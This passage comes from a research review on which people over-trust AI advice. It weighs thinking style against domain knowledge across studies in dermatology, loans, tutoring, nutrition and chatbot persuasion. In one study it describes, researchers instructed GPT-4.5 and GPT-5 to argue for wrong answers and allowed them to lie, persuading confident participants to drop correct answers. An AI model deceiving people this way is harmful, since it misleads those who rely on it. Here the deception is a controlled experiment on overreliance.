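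Comparison with the group that had no chatbot can partly separate skill at puzzles from resistance to bad advice. If people with a high need for cognition beat others by ten points unaided and by the same amount when the chatbot is wrong, their advantage lies in solving puzzles. A larger advantage when the chatbot is wrong would suggest that they also resist bad advice better. That would not show whether they resist it through habit or skill, and only problems that require separate, measurable knowledge could show whether the habit carries over to subjects they know nothing about. Jones and colleagues at least asked participants about their expertise, but Shaw and Nave had no measure of subject knowledge because their puzzles belong to no particular subject.

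The main finding still holds, because the comparison between right and wrong advice is a true experiment. It shows that a confident wrong answer from a chatbot makes many people do worse than they would have alone. The difficulty is only in explaining why some people are affected more than others.

### Weaker results with other tasks

If thinking style generally protects people from over-trusting AI, it should also predict who makes mistakes on questions about food, loans or law. The evidence from these tasks supports that idea much less.

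Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, asked 810 volunteers to judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. One of the myths was that pregnant women should eat for two. Participants could reveal ChatGPT's verdict on each statement, which was wrong for four of the ten, and could then reveal its explanation. They also filled in a questionnaire that measures vigilance, the habit of gathering and weighing information before deciding, and buckpassing, the habit of leaving decisions to others. One buckpassing item is "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me".

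Vigilance is closer than buckpassing to a reflective thinking style. More vigilant people spent longer on ChatGPT's explanations, about half a second more for each point on a 12-point scale, against an average of 14 seconds. But they were no less likely to look at its verdicts and did not report relying on them less. People who scored high on buckpassing looked at the verdict for 33 per cent of statements, compared with 25 per cent for low scorers, and reported relying on ChatGPT more. The link between buckpassing and looking at verdicts became borderline (p = 0.06) when Mei and colleagues controlled for age, education, nutrition knowledge and general opinion of AI.

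Mei and colleagues conclude that buckpassers are more susceptible to misinformation from AI. But their main tests covered whether people looked at the verdicts, reading time and self-reported reliance, not whether buckpassers accepted more of the wrong verdicts. Accuracy did not differ significantly between decision styles. People who looked at a wrong verdict got 23 per cent correct, against 57 per cent for those who didn't look, but people presumably look when they are unsure, so some of them would have been wrong anyway.

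The same analysis includes participants' ratings of their own nutrition knowledge, a rough measure of what they knew. The odds of looking at the verdict were 1.81 times as high for people who rated their knowledge average as for those who rated it above average. Going from the lowest to the highest possible buckpassing score multiplies the odds by about 1.78. So one step in self-rated knowledge made about as much difference as the full range of this decision style, although people who think they know the answer have less reason to look.

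Need for cognition itself did not predict performance in a loan-approval task either. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people practise on eight loan applications, with feedback, and then accept or reject eight more. Most saw an AI's recommendation, which was right for five of the final eight, and many also saw an explanation of it. Cau and Spano found no difference between people with high and low need for cognition, split at the median, in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how difficult they found the task. Using the full range of scores gave the same result. By contrast, when the AI reported high confidence in its recommendation, the odds that people agreed with it were more than three times as high.

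This null result concerns overall accuracy, not how often people accepted wrong recommendations. If reflective people were merely more suspicious of the AI, they would do better on the three applications it got wrong and worse on the five it got right, so their overall accuracy might hardly change. The result does count against the idea that reflective people are much better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, because that would raise their accuracy on both sets of applications.

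Cau and Spano suggest that the task was too complex and unfamiliar for differences in need for cognition to show. Participants knew little about loan approval, rating their experience at 1.8 out of 5 on average, and had to weigh eleven facts about each applicant. If catching a mistake requires both the willingness to check and the knowledge to check against, a reflective style should be of little use in this task. But the result would be the same if need for cognition never made much difference to how people use AI.

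Cau and Spano cite two other experiments with results similar to the loan study's. In their own earlier experiment on job applications, people with high and low need for cognition did not differ in accuracy or overreliance. In a maze-solving experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, need for cognition did not change how explanations affected overreliance. Cau and Spano also cite a contrasting result from Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people with high need for cognition generally did better at a nutrition task.

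In a second paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) combined data from the loan and job-application experiments and did find a surprising effect of need for cognition. They looked at cases where the AI was wrong and reported low confidence. Some participants had seen a local explanation, which shows how much each fact about the applicant contributed to the recommendation, while others had seen a more general account of how the AI decides. Among people with a low need for cognition, the local explanation cut the copying of wrong recommendations from about 28 to 11 per cent. Among people with a high need for cognition, it raised copying from about 17 to 24 per cent.

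Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking engage more deeply with the explanation and end up rationalising the AI's mistake. This is plausible and fits dual-process theorists' warning that effortful thinking doesn't guarantee a right answer. But the finding is based on only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041). It also reuses data from the loan study, so it isn't independent evidence about the trait. For now, it is better treated as a hypothesis than as evidence that reflection backfires.

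Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used questions that few people could answer by reasoning alone. Each of the 192 participants was given four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question alone, discussed it with a chatbot, and answered it again. Afterwards they took several reasoning tests, including a second version of the Cognitive Reflection Test and a numeracy test.

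Scores on the reflection test were not significantly related to accuracy (p = 0.37). Accuracy correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and with skill at short logical arguments called syllogisms (0.15). In the regressions, neither numeracy nor reflection predicted any of the outcomes. These results do not establish that reasoning ability makes no difference, especially as some of the regressions ran into technical problems.

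The study also has little power to show who resists wrong advice. Recchia and colleagues chose the four questions so that the chatbot's initial answer was wrong on exactly one, which gave each person only one real chance to reject a mistake. On a single two-option question, a careful person and a careless one will often get the same score by luck. Still, the result is roughly what the knowledge account predicts, since a reflective person who knows no Lojban has little to check the chatbot's answer against.

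### Why reflective people might follow AI more

Reflection could make someone more sceptical of AI, but it could equally lead them to follow its advice, because an AI that is right more often than they are is worth following even if it makes mistakes. The second possibility is easy to overlook in all these experiments.

In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with law and Lojban, participants were right 55 per cent of the time before they consulted the chatbot and 71 per cent afterwards. The chatbot's initial answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so the participants as a group would have done slightly better by accepting all of them. The researchers had told participants that the chatbot was usually right, and a person who thought carefully about that might well have decided to defer to it.

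In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, following the chatbot was not a bad policy, although it was wrong about half the time. Averaged across right and wrong advice, accuracy was about 51 per cent for people with the chatbot and 46 per cent for people without it. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational and can be the best choice when the system is better than the person.

How sceptical a person should be therefore depends on how well they would do alone. Someone who solves 80 per cent of the puzzles would score 30 percentage points lower by always copying a chatbot that is right half the time, while someone who solves 30 per cent would score 20 points higher. If reflective people reject more advice on these puzzles, they may be responding sensibly to their own ability. On a subject they know nothing about, they would sensibly accept more advice, and a researcher who equated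 reflection with scepticism would wrongly conclude that they had stopped reflecting.

Among the volunteers who judged statements about food, those with graduate education, or working towards it, were more likely to consult ChatGPT than those with a high-school education or less, and they reported relying on it more. Education is not the same as a reflective thinking style, so this is only a hint, but the more educated volunteers can't easily be described as unwilling to think.

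## Experiments that compare experts with novices

Comparing experts with novices tests the knowledge account more directly than any experiment with reasoning puzzles does. Most of these comparisons come from medicine. Several support the knowledge account less strongly than they first appear to when we consider how well people did without AI and how much good advice the experts rejected.

### Doctors and lay people diagnosing skin disease

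*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) provides the strongest evidence that domain knowledge predicts who over-trusts AI. In the first of its two experiments, 623 lay people read a short guide to the signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and practised on two examples. They then judged whether moles in photographs were melanoma or harmless. An AI model gave its verdict on each of 12 images, which the researchers had chosen so that exactly ten of the verdicts were correct.

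Some participants saw only the model's verdict and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the model, a few similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can process images. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the model's verdict and asked it to justify that verdict from the image, so whenever the model was wrong, GPT-4V produced reasons for a wrong answer. When the model mistook one harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, the explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half", which was a fair description of the mole and one of the signs in the guide.

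The table gives the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Overall accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent, but only because the AI was right so often. A wrong verdict lowered accuracy more than a right one raised it, and written explanations increased both effects. The extra harm from explanations was not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.11), but the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with an explanation than with the verdict alone (p = 0.03).

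The second experiment involved 153 primary care doctors. Wrong advice hardly affected their accuracy, which changed by at most about two points with any kind of explanation, and none of these changes was reliable. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, quotes Xu's interpretation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, while a lay person uses the same explanation to form an opinion. This interpretation matches the knowledge account, since only the doctors had training to check the AI against.

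### Why the doctors had little to lose

The two groups did different tasks, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Lay people chose between two answers. Doctors looked at a photograph of a skin condition and typed in up to three diagnoses, helped by an auto-complete list of 445 diseases. The doctors' task was so hard that without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time.

Wrong advice can't lower an unaided accuracy of 11.5 per cent by much. Suppose a doctor sees a rash caused by Lyme disease and writes "psoriasis", then changes the answer to "eczema" because the AI wrongly suggests it. The doctor has followed wrong advice, but accuracy hasn't changed because both answers are wrong. The unaided answer is already wrong in about 88 cases in 100, so a measure based on accuracy would miss most of the overreliance.

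A rough calculation shows that the experiment could hardly have distinguished doctors who were immune to bad advice from doctors who were as suggestible as lay people. Wrong AI verdicts lowered the lay people's accuracy by 15 to 21 points from about 70, a loss of between a fifth and a third of their right answers, assuming that the images the AI got wrong were about as hard for them as the others. If the doctors had lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen by only 2.4 to 3.5 points. They saw some 380 wrong suggestions in all, about two and a half each, so they would have lost roughly 9 to 13 right answers, or two or three for each of the four kinds of explanation.

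The doctors did not readily follow correct advice either. With the AI's help, 33 per cent of their first diagnoses were right, while the AI was right about 79 per cent of the time. They therefore put its diagnosis first in at most about 42 per cent of the cases it got right. But the right diagnosis was among their three 59.6 per cent of the time, up from 16.1 per cent without AI. Many doctors seem to have kept their own diagnosis at the top and added the AI's below it. This is a sensible way to hedge, and it protects a correct first diagnosis from a wrong suggestion even if the doctor doesn't notice the error.

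The doctors' confidence is better evidence that they benefited from the explanations. Without AI, their confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.08), but with written explanations the correlation was 0.49. Among lay people, a written explanation of a wrong verdict made confidence a worse guide to accuracy. The doctors may therefore have learned from the explanations when to doubt themselves, although we can infer little from their accuracy about how well they resisted bad advice.

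### Who counted as deferential

Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they got no answers right in the cases where the AI was wrong. Before seeing any advice, deferential lay people judged 65.8 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 72.5 per cent for other lay people. Deferential doctors scored about 19 percentage points lower than other doctors. Xu told Zewe that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

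The definition of "deferential" guarantees part of this result. A lay person who ignores the AI and is right about 70 per cent of images has a 9 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.3) of getting both of the AI's failures wrong and so counting as deferential. For someone who is right only half the time, the chance is 25 per cent. A doctor who ignores the AI, is right 11.5 per cent of the time and sees two or three wrong suggestions has about a 74 per cent chance of being wrong in all those cases. Because the label partly reflects low skill at the task, we should expect people classed as deferential to be weaker unaided.

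This problem also affects what would otherwise be the study's fairest comparison, in which Xu and colleagues gave the doctors' cases to 320 medical students to compare people with more and less medical training on the same task. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less (p = 0.005), with each difference adjusted for the other. The knowledge account predicts both differences. But people who know more will also get more of the hard cases right by themselves, and so avoid being labelled deferential without having to resist the AI's advice. However, knowledge of skin disease did not reliably predict accuracy among the doctors, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

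The same analysis included three questions modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The share of deferential participants was 4.4 percentage points lower for each extra point scored (p < 0.001). If each question was worth one point, the gap between participants with no right answers and those with three was about 13 percentage points, larger than the gap between students and doctors. So the best-known evidence that domain knowledge matters also suggests that reflectiveness or reasoning ability matters among people with medical training.

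Lay people who reported experience of skin disease were 13.5 percentage points more likely to be deferential (p = 0.001). Perhaps such experience makes people take a diagnosis more seriously without teaching them to judge whether it is right.

The doctors' resistance also depended on when they saw the advice. Some participants gave their own diagnosis first, while others saw the AI's suggestion from the start. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion first. Since a doctor's training is the same in both conditions, knowledge may protect people mainly when they use it before seeing the AI's answer. This fits Xu's idea that a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis already in mind.

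### Tutors who followed less advice of every kind

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, gave experts and novices the same task. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well. Good praise is specific and refers to the student's effort, so "good job" doesn't qualify. After a short training module on this, everyone judged 20 examples without AI and 20 in each of four conditions with AI. In each of those four conditions, the AI judged 16 of the 20 examples correctly.

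The table covers the condition without AI and the simplest condition with AI, in which participants saw only the AI's label, "correct" or "incorrect". For the condition without AI, an item counts as one the AI got wrong if the AI would have mislabeled it.

| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items, no AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy on all items, AI label | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Errors on items the AI got wrong, no AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
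| Errors on items the AI got wrong, AI label | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Errors on items the AI got right, no AI | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Errors on items the AI got right, AI label | 20.6% | 13.4% |

The tutors overrelied less, following 66.0 per cent of wrong labels against 75.5 per cent for the non-tutors (p = 0.034). But most of these errors would have happened anyway. Without AI, the error rates were 51.6 per cent for tutors and 53.6 per cent for non-tutors, so the wrong labels added about 14 and 22 points respectively. The tutors still did better on this measure, but the difference is less certain, because each participant saw only four wrong labels in this condition and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the two increases differ reliably.

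The last two rows suggest why the tutors followed fewer wrong labels. They also followed fewer right ones. When the AI was right, its label reduced the non-tutors' errors by about 9 points and the tutors' by only 4.5. Putting both kinds of label together gives these values for discrimination (d′) and the criterion (c):

Tutors: d′ = z(0.794) − z(0.660) ≈ 0.41, c ≈ −0.62

Non-tutors: d′ = z(0.866) − z(0.755) ≈ 0.42, c ≈ −0.90

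The two groups were equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones. They differed only in how readily they followed labels, whether right or wrong. The same was true in the three conditions where the AI also highlighted parts of the text, gave written reasons, or did both. In each of these, d′ differed between the groups by at most about 0.04.

The effect of the tutors' reluctance depends on how accurate the AI is. With an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time, the non-tutors did slightly better. At the rates in the table, the tutors would have done better only if the AI had been right less than about 57 per cent of the time, in which case the study could have reported the same behaviour as a benefit of expertise.

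Written explanations from the AI also led the tutors to follow more of its wrong labels (75.0 per cent, up from 66.0 per cent). With these explanations, the tutors no longer differed reliably from the non-tutors, who followed 79.7 per cent. If the tutors had known more about praise, they should have been good at spotting a bad argument about it.

But the tutors apparently had no more knowledge that helped with this task than the non-tutors did. They were no more accurate without AI, perhaps because the training module had taught everyone the same rules. The experiment is therefore a poor test of the knowledge account. It suggests that people who have an expert's job without knowing more than others can become warier of advice but no better at judging it.

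### When experts reject good advice

Liu's stress test shows the same caution among people with much more experience. Liu reanalysed two experiments by other researchers. In one, 244 non-experts judged art. In the other, 223 dermatology professionals with an average of 15.5 years of experience judged skin cases. Each participant made 24 judgments, and the AI was wrong in five of them.

| | Non-experts judging art | Dermatology professionals |
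|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy after wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Change, in percentage points | −17.2 | −7.1 |
| Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 33% | 15% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 31% | 10% |

Wrong advice lowered the professionals' accuracy less than half as much as the other group's. The two groups started from almost the same accuracy, so this can't be because the professionals had less accuracy to lose, as it could be in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Liu warns that the difference is only descriptive, because both the tasks and the people differed. Anyone may defer to advice differently when judging a picture than when judging a patient's skin.

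The last two rows correspond to 1 − RSR and to RAIR. The professionals rarely gave up a right answer, but they were even less likely to correct a wrong one. Neither group was more willing to change an answer when the AI was right than when it was wrong. If professional knowledge had helped people recognise good advice, we would expect at least the dermatologists and their colleagues to change their answers more readily when the AI was right. Professionals' mistakes may be harder to correct because professionals are often sure of them, but then their knowledge doesn't help against those mistakes.

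Liu also found that, among the people who judged art, those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse on the 19 judgments for which it was right, with a correlation of −0.42. We would expect this trade-off if people differed mainly in how willing they were to follow the AI, not in how well they judged its answers. The trade-off was weaker among the dermatology professionals, so some of the differences between them may reflect better judgment.

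Other researchers have often reported that experts underuse good advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and professional forecasters lost accuracy by giving too little weight to algorithms. They conclude from this literature that the main cause is how expert people feel, since those who feel more capable are less willing to defer.

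Wolczynski and colleagues' own experiment supports the idea that feeling expert is enough to change behaviour. Participants, who needed no professional qualification, rated their own financial expertise and made a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. Self-rated experts accepted less advice as the experiment went on, although all of it was appropriate and nobody learned which answers were right. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's advice with one's own opinion. When the AI gave no advice on some decisions, people who felt expert accepted more of the advice it did give, while those who didn't tended to accept less.

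This complicates both explanations of over-trust. The knowledge explanation is that experts accept fewer wrong answers because they recognise them, but people who have only an expert's confidence will also accept fewer. The thinking-style explanation is that people who make the effort to check should be better judges of advice, but Wolczynski and colleagues' results suggest that people who keep comparing the AI's answers with their own may eventually tire of comparing and ignore the AI.

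On the cases where the AI was wrong, the dermatology professionals were right only about half the time, and the primary care doctors were right about one time in nine. Both groups had enough room to improve that they had good reason to listen to the AI, provided they could tell when to. Rejecting a lot of correct advice can still make sense for experts who do better than the AI on their own.

### Earlier experiments with doctors

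Earlier medical studies had tested whether expertise protects doctors from bad advice, with less clear-cut results. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* (Gaube et al., 2021) summarises an experiment that showed chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to two groups of doctors. One group were radiologists, who read such images for a living, and the other worked in internal or emergency medicine. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they attributed it to an AI or a radiologist.

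Wrong advice swayed doctors in both groups, whichever source they believed it came from, but it swayed the internal medicine and emergency doctors more than the radiologists. This comparison is in some ways better evidence for the knowledge account than one between doctors and the public, because all the participants had been to medical school and were used to being responsible for patients. The radiologists differed mainly in their practice with X-rays. Their knowledge reduced the effect of wrong advice but did not remove it, and Gaube and colleagues also found that doctors with the same level of expertise varied widely.

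The supposed source of the advice made no difference, which suggests that at least part of the problem isn't specific to AI. A doctor who accepts a bad diagnosis as readily from a colleague as from a machine over-trusts advice in general. Gaube and colleagues point out that AI could still be worse in one respect, because doctors usually look at a case before consulting a colleague and then discuss it, whereas a finished answer on a screen may lead them to search for confirmation.

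In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy among inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists, but affected the very experienced least. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, likewise cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI answers more often than others do.

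*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu et al., 2024) found that neither years of experience nor specialisation reliably predicted how much AI would help or harm a radiologist reading chest X-rays. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), dermatologists' accuracy improved when an AI added explanations to its predictions, but the improvement was unrelated to their self-reported experience (a correlation of −0.08 among 61 dermatologists).

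These results conflict less than they seem to. Gaube et al. and Dratsch et al. examined the effect of wrong advice separately, while the other two studies examined the overall effect of AI or of its explanations. If experience makes radiologists less willing to follow any advice, experience could predict overreliance without predicting whether AI helps overall.

Specialists differ less from one another in relevant knowledge than they do from everyone else. A radiologist in the fifth year of practice already knows most of what is needed to read a routine X-ray, and fifteen more years may add little. A study that covers only radiologists may therefore find no effect of experience, even if knowing nothing about X-rays would be a serious handicap. Years in the job are also a crude measure of knowledge. Comparing doctors with the public gives a much wider range of knowledge, but the two groups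 also differ in many other ways.

None of these studies supports the idea that training makes doctors immune to AI errors. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a trial at several hospitals in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 per cent when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. The size of such losses will have changed as AI systems and doctors' experience of them changed, so older figures are a poor guide to how often doctors are misled today. They are more useful as evidence that professionals who know enough to do a task can still abandon the right answer after seeing a wrong one from an AI.

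### What else separates experts from novices

Researchers can't randomly assign people to be experts, so when experts resist wrong advice better than novices, the reason may be a difference other than expertise, most obviously age. The dermatology professionals in Liu's analysis were 44 on average, and the people who judged art were 30. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the tutors were younger than the non-tutors (22 versus 39 on average), so their greater caution might be due to their age rather than to tutoring. Age is a less likely explanation for Xu and colleagues' main result, since their doctors and lay participants were both in their early thirties on average.

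Xu and colleagues also recruited the two groups differently, finding lay people through Prolific and Facebook and doctors through hospital contacts and online medical networks. People who regularly do paid studies may have learned to work fast, while a doctor who volunteers for a study of medical AI is probably interested in the subject. Recruiting online also makes it harder to know who is taking part. The analyses of the doctors include an under-18 age group, so at least one participant either gave the wrong age or was not a doctor.

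Accountability could also explain some of the average difference between professionals and the public. Doctors are responsible for the diagnoses they sign, and years of this may instil a habit of double-checking that persists in an experiment where nothing is at stake. If so, this habit protects them from over-trusting the AI, rather than their knowledge of skin disease. Accountability doesn't make everyone check, though, since some lawyers have filed court documents with citations that a chatbot had invented.

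Confidence is harder to separate from knowledge because knowing a subject is a good reason to be confident about it. But confidence makes people follow less advice, whether right or wrong, whereas knowledge should also help them tell right advice from wrong. Chen and colleagues' tutors and Liu's dermatology professionals look more like confident people than like good judges of advice. Xu and colleagues analysed accuracy, not how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses, so their results don't show which description fits their doctors better.

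Experts may also differ from novices in thinking style, the rival explanation for who over-trusts AI. Medical schools select students who do well in demanding exams, and people who dislike effortful thought are less likely to apply. Training may strengthen the habit of effortful thought, since doctors learn to list several possible diagnoses before settling on one. A doctor who rejects an AI's wrong answer about a mole may therefore do so because of medical knowledge or because of a thinking style that predates medical school.

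Xu and colleagues can't rule out thinking style as the reason doctors seemed to resist wrong answers, because they gave the reflection questions to doctors and medical students but not to lay people. Adjusting for the answers would not have removed the problem entirely, since three puzzles measure thinking style only roughly. Testing the doctors on a subject they had never studied would also have helped. If they had resisted wrong answers about contract law as well as they seemed to resist wrong answers about rashes, their knowledge of medicine could not have been the reason. But in all these experiments, the experts worked only within their own field.

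## Studies that measure style and knowledge in the same people

Few researchers have measured thinking style and domain knowledge in the same people, which is the most direct way to compare the two. In the largest such study, Jones and colleagues conclude that a willingness to think carefully about an AI's arguments may help people resist them more than expertise does. They have fairly good evidence that thinking style matters, although the effect is small. Their evidence that expertise doesn't matter is much weaker, and one of their own results suggests that it does.

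### An advisor that argues for either answer

Jones and colleagues wrote 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, aiming for ones that people often get wrong. In a trial run, only 19 per cent of the 90 students correctly answered a version of the pond problem with a rock in a canoe. Participants in the main experiments answered all 30 questions alone and stated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of them with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

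The advisor was a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, where some participants talked to another person instead. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. Some experiments included another group that got two of each. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant's first answer. Participants knew only that the advisor might not always be correct.

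Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table shows how often the chatbot persuaded participants in the fifth conversation, depending on its record in the first four.

| Fifth question | Right four times | Wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Participant sure and right, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
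| Participant sure and right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People who got feedback learned to discount a chatbot that kept getting things wrong, but without feedback its record made no reliable difference. The last two rows come from the third experiment, where the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average). After being wrong four times, the chatbot still persuaded almost half of them to abandon the right answer, compared with about 3 per cent who would have switched by chance.

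People without feedback still resisted some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of that experiment, which also used questions they felt sure about, the chatbot persuaded them 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. But resisting some of its wrong answers didn't make them warier of it later. If that is generally true, someone who catches a chatbot's mistake about physics will be no more careful when it answers a question about tax law, and will be protected only by what they know or work out about each new question.

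### Need for cognition and expertise compared

After the last conversation, the 671 psychology students in the first three experiments filled in a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Three of its statements, such as "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much", concern need for cognition. Participants in all four experiments also rated how much they had studied physics, logic and probability, on a five-point scale from "none" to "advanced" (a college major or professional work).

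The advisor persuaded people 3.9 percentage points less often for each standard deviation increase in their need for cognition (p = 0.005). Expertise made no reliable difference when Jones and colleagues pooled the subject areas (p = 0.40), nor in physics (p = 0.65) or logic (p = 0.92). People who had studied more probability were slightly easier to persuade (p = 0.036), but with several tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

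The effect of need for cognition is modest. Someone one standard deviation above average would give in about 8 percentage points less often than someone one standard deviation below. For comparison, feedback cut the success of the consistently wrong chatbot from 48 to 21 per cent. Need for cognition was also one of ten traits tested, which makes a chance finding more likely. After correction for this, its link with persuasion falls just short of significance (p = 0.054), although its link with how far people's confidence shifted remains significant (p = 0.009). As with the expertise ratings, people answered these questions after the conversations, so seeing their answers marked wrong may have affected some scores.

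Finding a reliable effect of need for cognition but not of expertise doesn't establish that need for cognition has the larger effect. Jones and colleagues report no test of the difference, and for expertise they give only a test statistic, not an effect size. If they estimated both effects about equally precisely, their data are compatible with an effect of expertise anywhere from about 4 points per standard deviation in one direction to 1.5 points in the other. Depending on the direction, expertise could matter as much as need for cognition.

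### How little the expertise question measured

People who scored high on the expertise scale did only slightly better when they answered the questions on their own. They should have done much better if the scale measured useful knowledge. The coefficient is 0.07 in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of being right. This multiplies the odds by about 1.07, which takes someone from 50 per cent correct to just under 52.

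The paper does not specify whether that is the gain per step of the scale or per standard deviation, but the two are probably similar, since the standard deviation of such ratings tends to be about one step. Going from "none" to "advanced" would then add about 0.28, or 7 percentage points, so people with professional training in a subject would get about 57 per cent of its questions right, against 50 per cent for people who had never studied it. The result is highly significant (p < 0.001) only because the experiments collected thousands of answers.

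This is partly because the question measures how much people have studied, not what they learned, and partly because the researchers looked for questions that mislead people. Someone who took physics at school can still get the canoe question wrong. Even when participants were at least 90 per cent confident in an answer, it was wrong 45 per cent of the time. If a step of expertise adds less than two points to people's chance of finding the right answer, we shouldn't expect it to add much more to their chance of defending it. A study of this size would usually miss an effect of two points.

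The researchers chose each participant's discussion questions by how confident and how correct that participant had been, which also removed most of the advantage that knowledge normally gives. In the first four conversations, a student who got 20 of the 30 questions right and a student who got 10 right would both discuss two questions they had answered correctly and two they hadn't. This is a sensible way to study persuasion, and it avoids the near-tautology that people who know the answer give the right answer. But it means that expertise could help only in ways that remain when people are right equally often and about equally confident.

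Knowledge could protect people partly by making them more confident. The analysis of need for cognition adjusts for people's initial confidence. Jones and colleagues don't state whether the analysis of expertise does too. If it does, it would hide any protection that works through confidence, but that protection would be small with this measure of expertise. Each step up in expertise went with about one percentage point more confidence, and each ten points of confidence lowered the log-odds of being persuaded by about 0.20. Moving from "none" to "advanced" expertise would therefore reduce persuasion by about two percentage points through confidence.

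A more serious problem is that "persuasion" includes being talked into the right answer. Suppose the advisor is right half the time, and a novice gives in to 75 per cent of both its right and its wrong arguments, while an expert gives in to 90 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Both give in 75 per cent of the time, so an analysis of overall persuasion would find that expertise makes no difference, although the expert is a far better judge. Adjusting for whether the advisor was right, as the researchers did for need for cognition, doesn't solve this, because it accounts for the average difference between right and wrong arguments but would still miss whether experts respond to that difference more than novices do.

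The result for need for cognition has the same problem, in the other direction. People who enjoy thinking gave in less often across right and wrong arguments combined, which would also happen if they were simply more stubborn. In signal detection terms, the finding is about the criterion (c) and doesn't show whether they are better at telling good advice from bad (d′).

### Being sure of the right answer

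Jones and colleagues have better evidence about knowledge in another part of their paper, where they look at how sure people were of a particular answer and whether it was right. They pooled the conversations with chatbots in which the advisor's position didn't depend on its record. These are the predicted rates of persuasion:

| First answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right (so the advisor is wrong) | 82% | 60% |
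| Wrong (so the advisor is right) | 83% | 77% |

Confidence made people harder to move, by 22 points when they were right but only 6 when they were wrong. Stubbornness alone would have made the two differences equal. If the two rows are treated as wrong and right advice, d′, which measures how well people told the two apart, rises from about 0.04 at 50 per cent confidence to about 0.49 at 90 per cent, while c, which measures their reluctance to give in, rises from −0.93 to −0.50.

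The natural explanation is that people who are sure and right often have good reasons, such as remembering Archimedes, and can use them to find the flaw in the chatbot's argument, while people who are sure and wrong have only the feeling of being right, so a good argument can change their minds. Results from another part of the third experiment fit this explanation. Some participants saw only a one-line hint giving the advisor's answer, with no argument. Without feedback, they followed 25 per cent of right hints and 32 per cent of wrong ones that contradicted them, so they were no better at resisting the wrong ones. Apparently the argument gave the other participants something to test.

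This analysis was exploratory, and the people who were sure and right may also have been more careful thinkers. Some false positions are also hard to argue for. One question described a sourdough starter that doubles every day and fills its jar on day ten. GPT-4.5 gave up in 54 per cent of the conversations in which it had to argue that the jar was half full on day five. But excluding conversations in which the chatbot gave up made the effect of confidence slightly stronger.

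Knowledge still often failed to protect people. At 90 per cent confidence, 60 per cent of those who had the right answer gave it up. How much knowledge a person needs may also depend on who is arguing. On the last question of the fourth experiment, human advisors persuaded people 65 per cent of the time when the advisors were right and 33 per cent when they were wrong. GPT-5 persuaded people 78 per cent of the time when it was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong. The human advisors often knew little about the subject and made things up, so participants could spot their errors with knowledge that might not have been enough against a fluent chatbot.

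### Why an effect of knowledge can disappear

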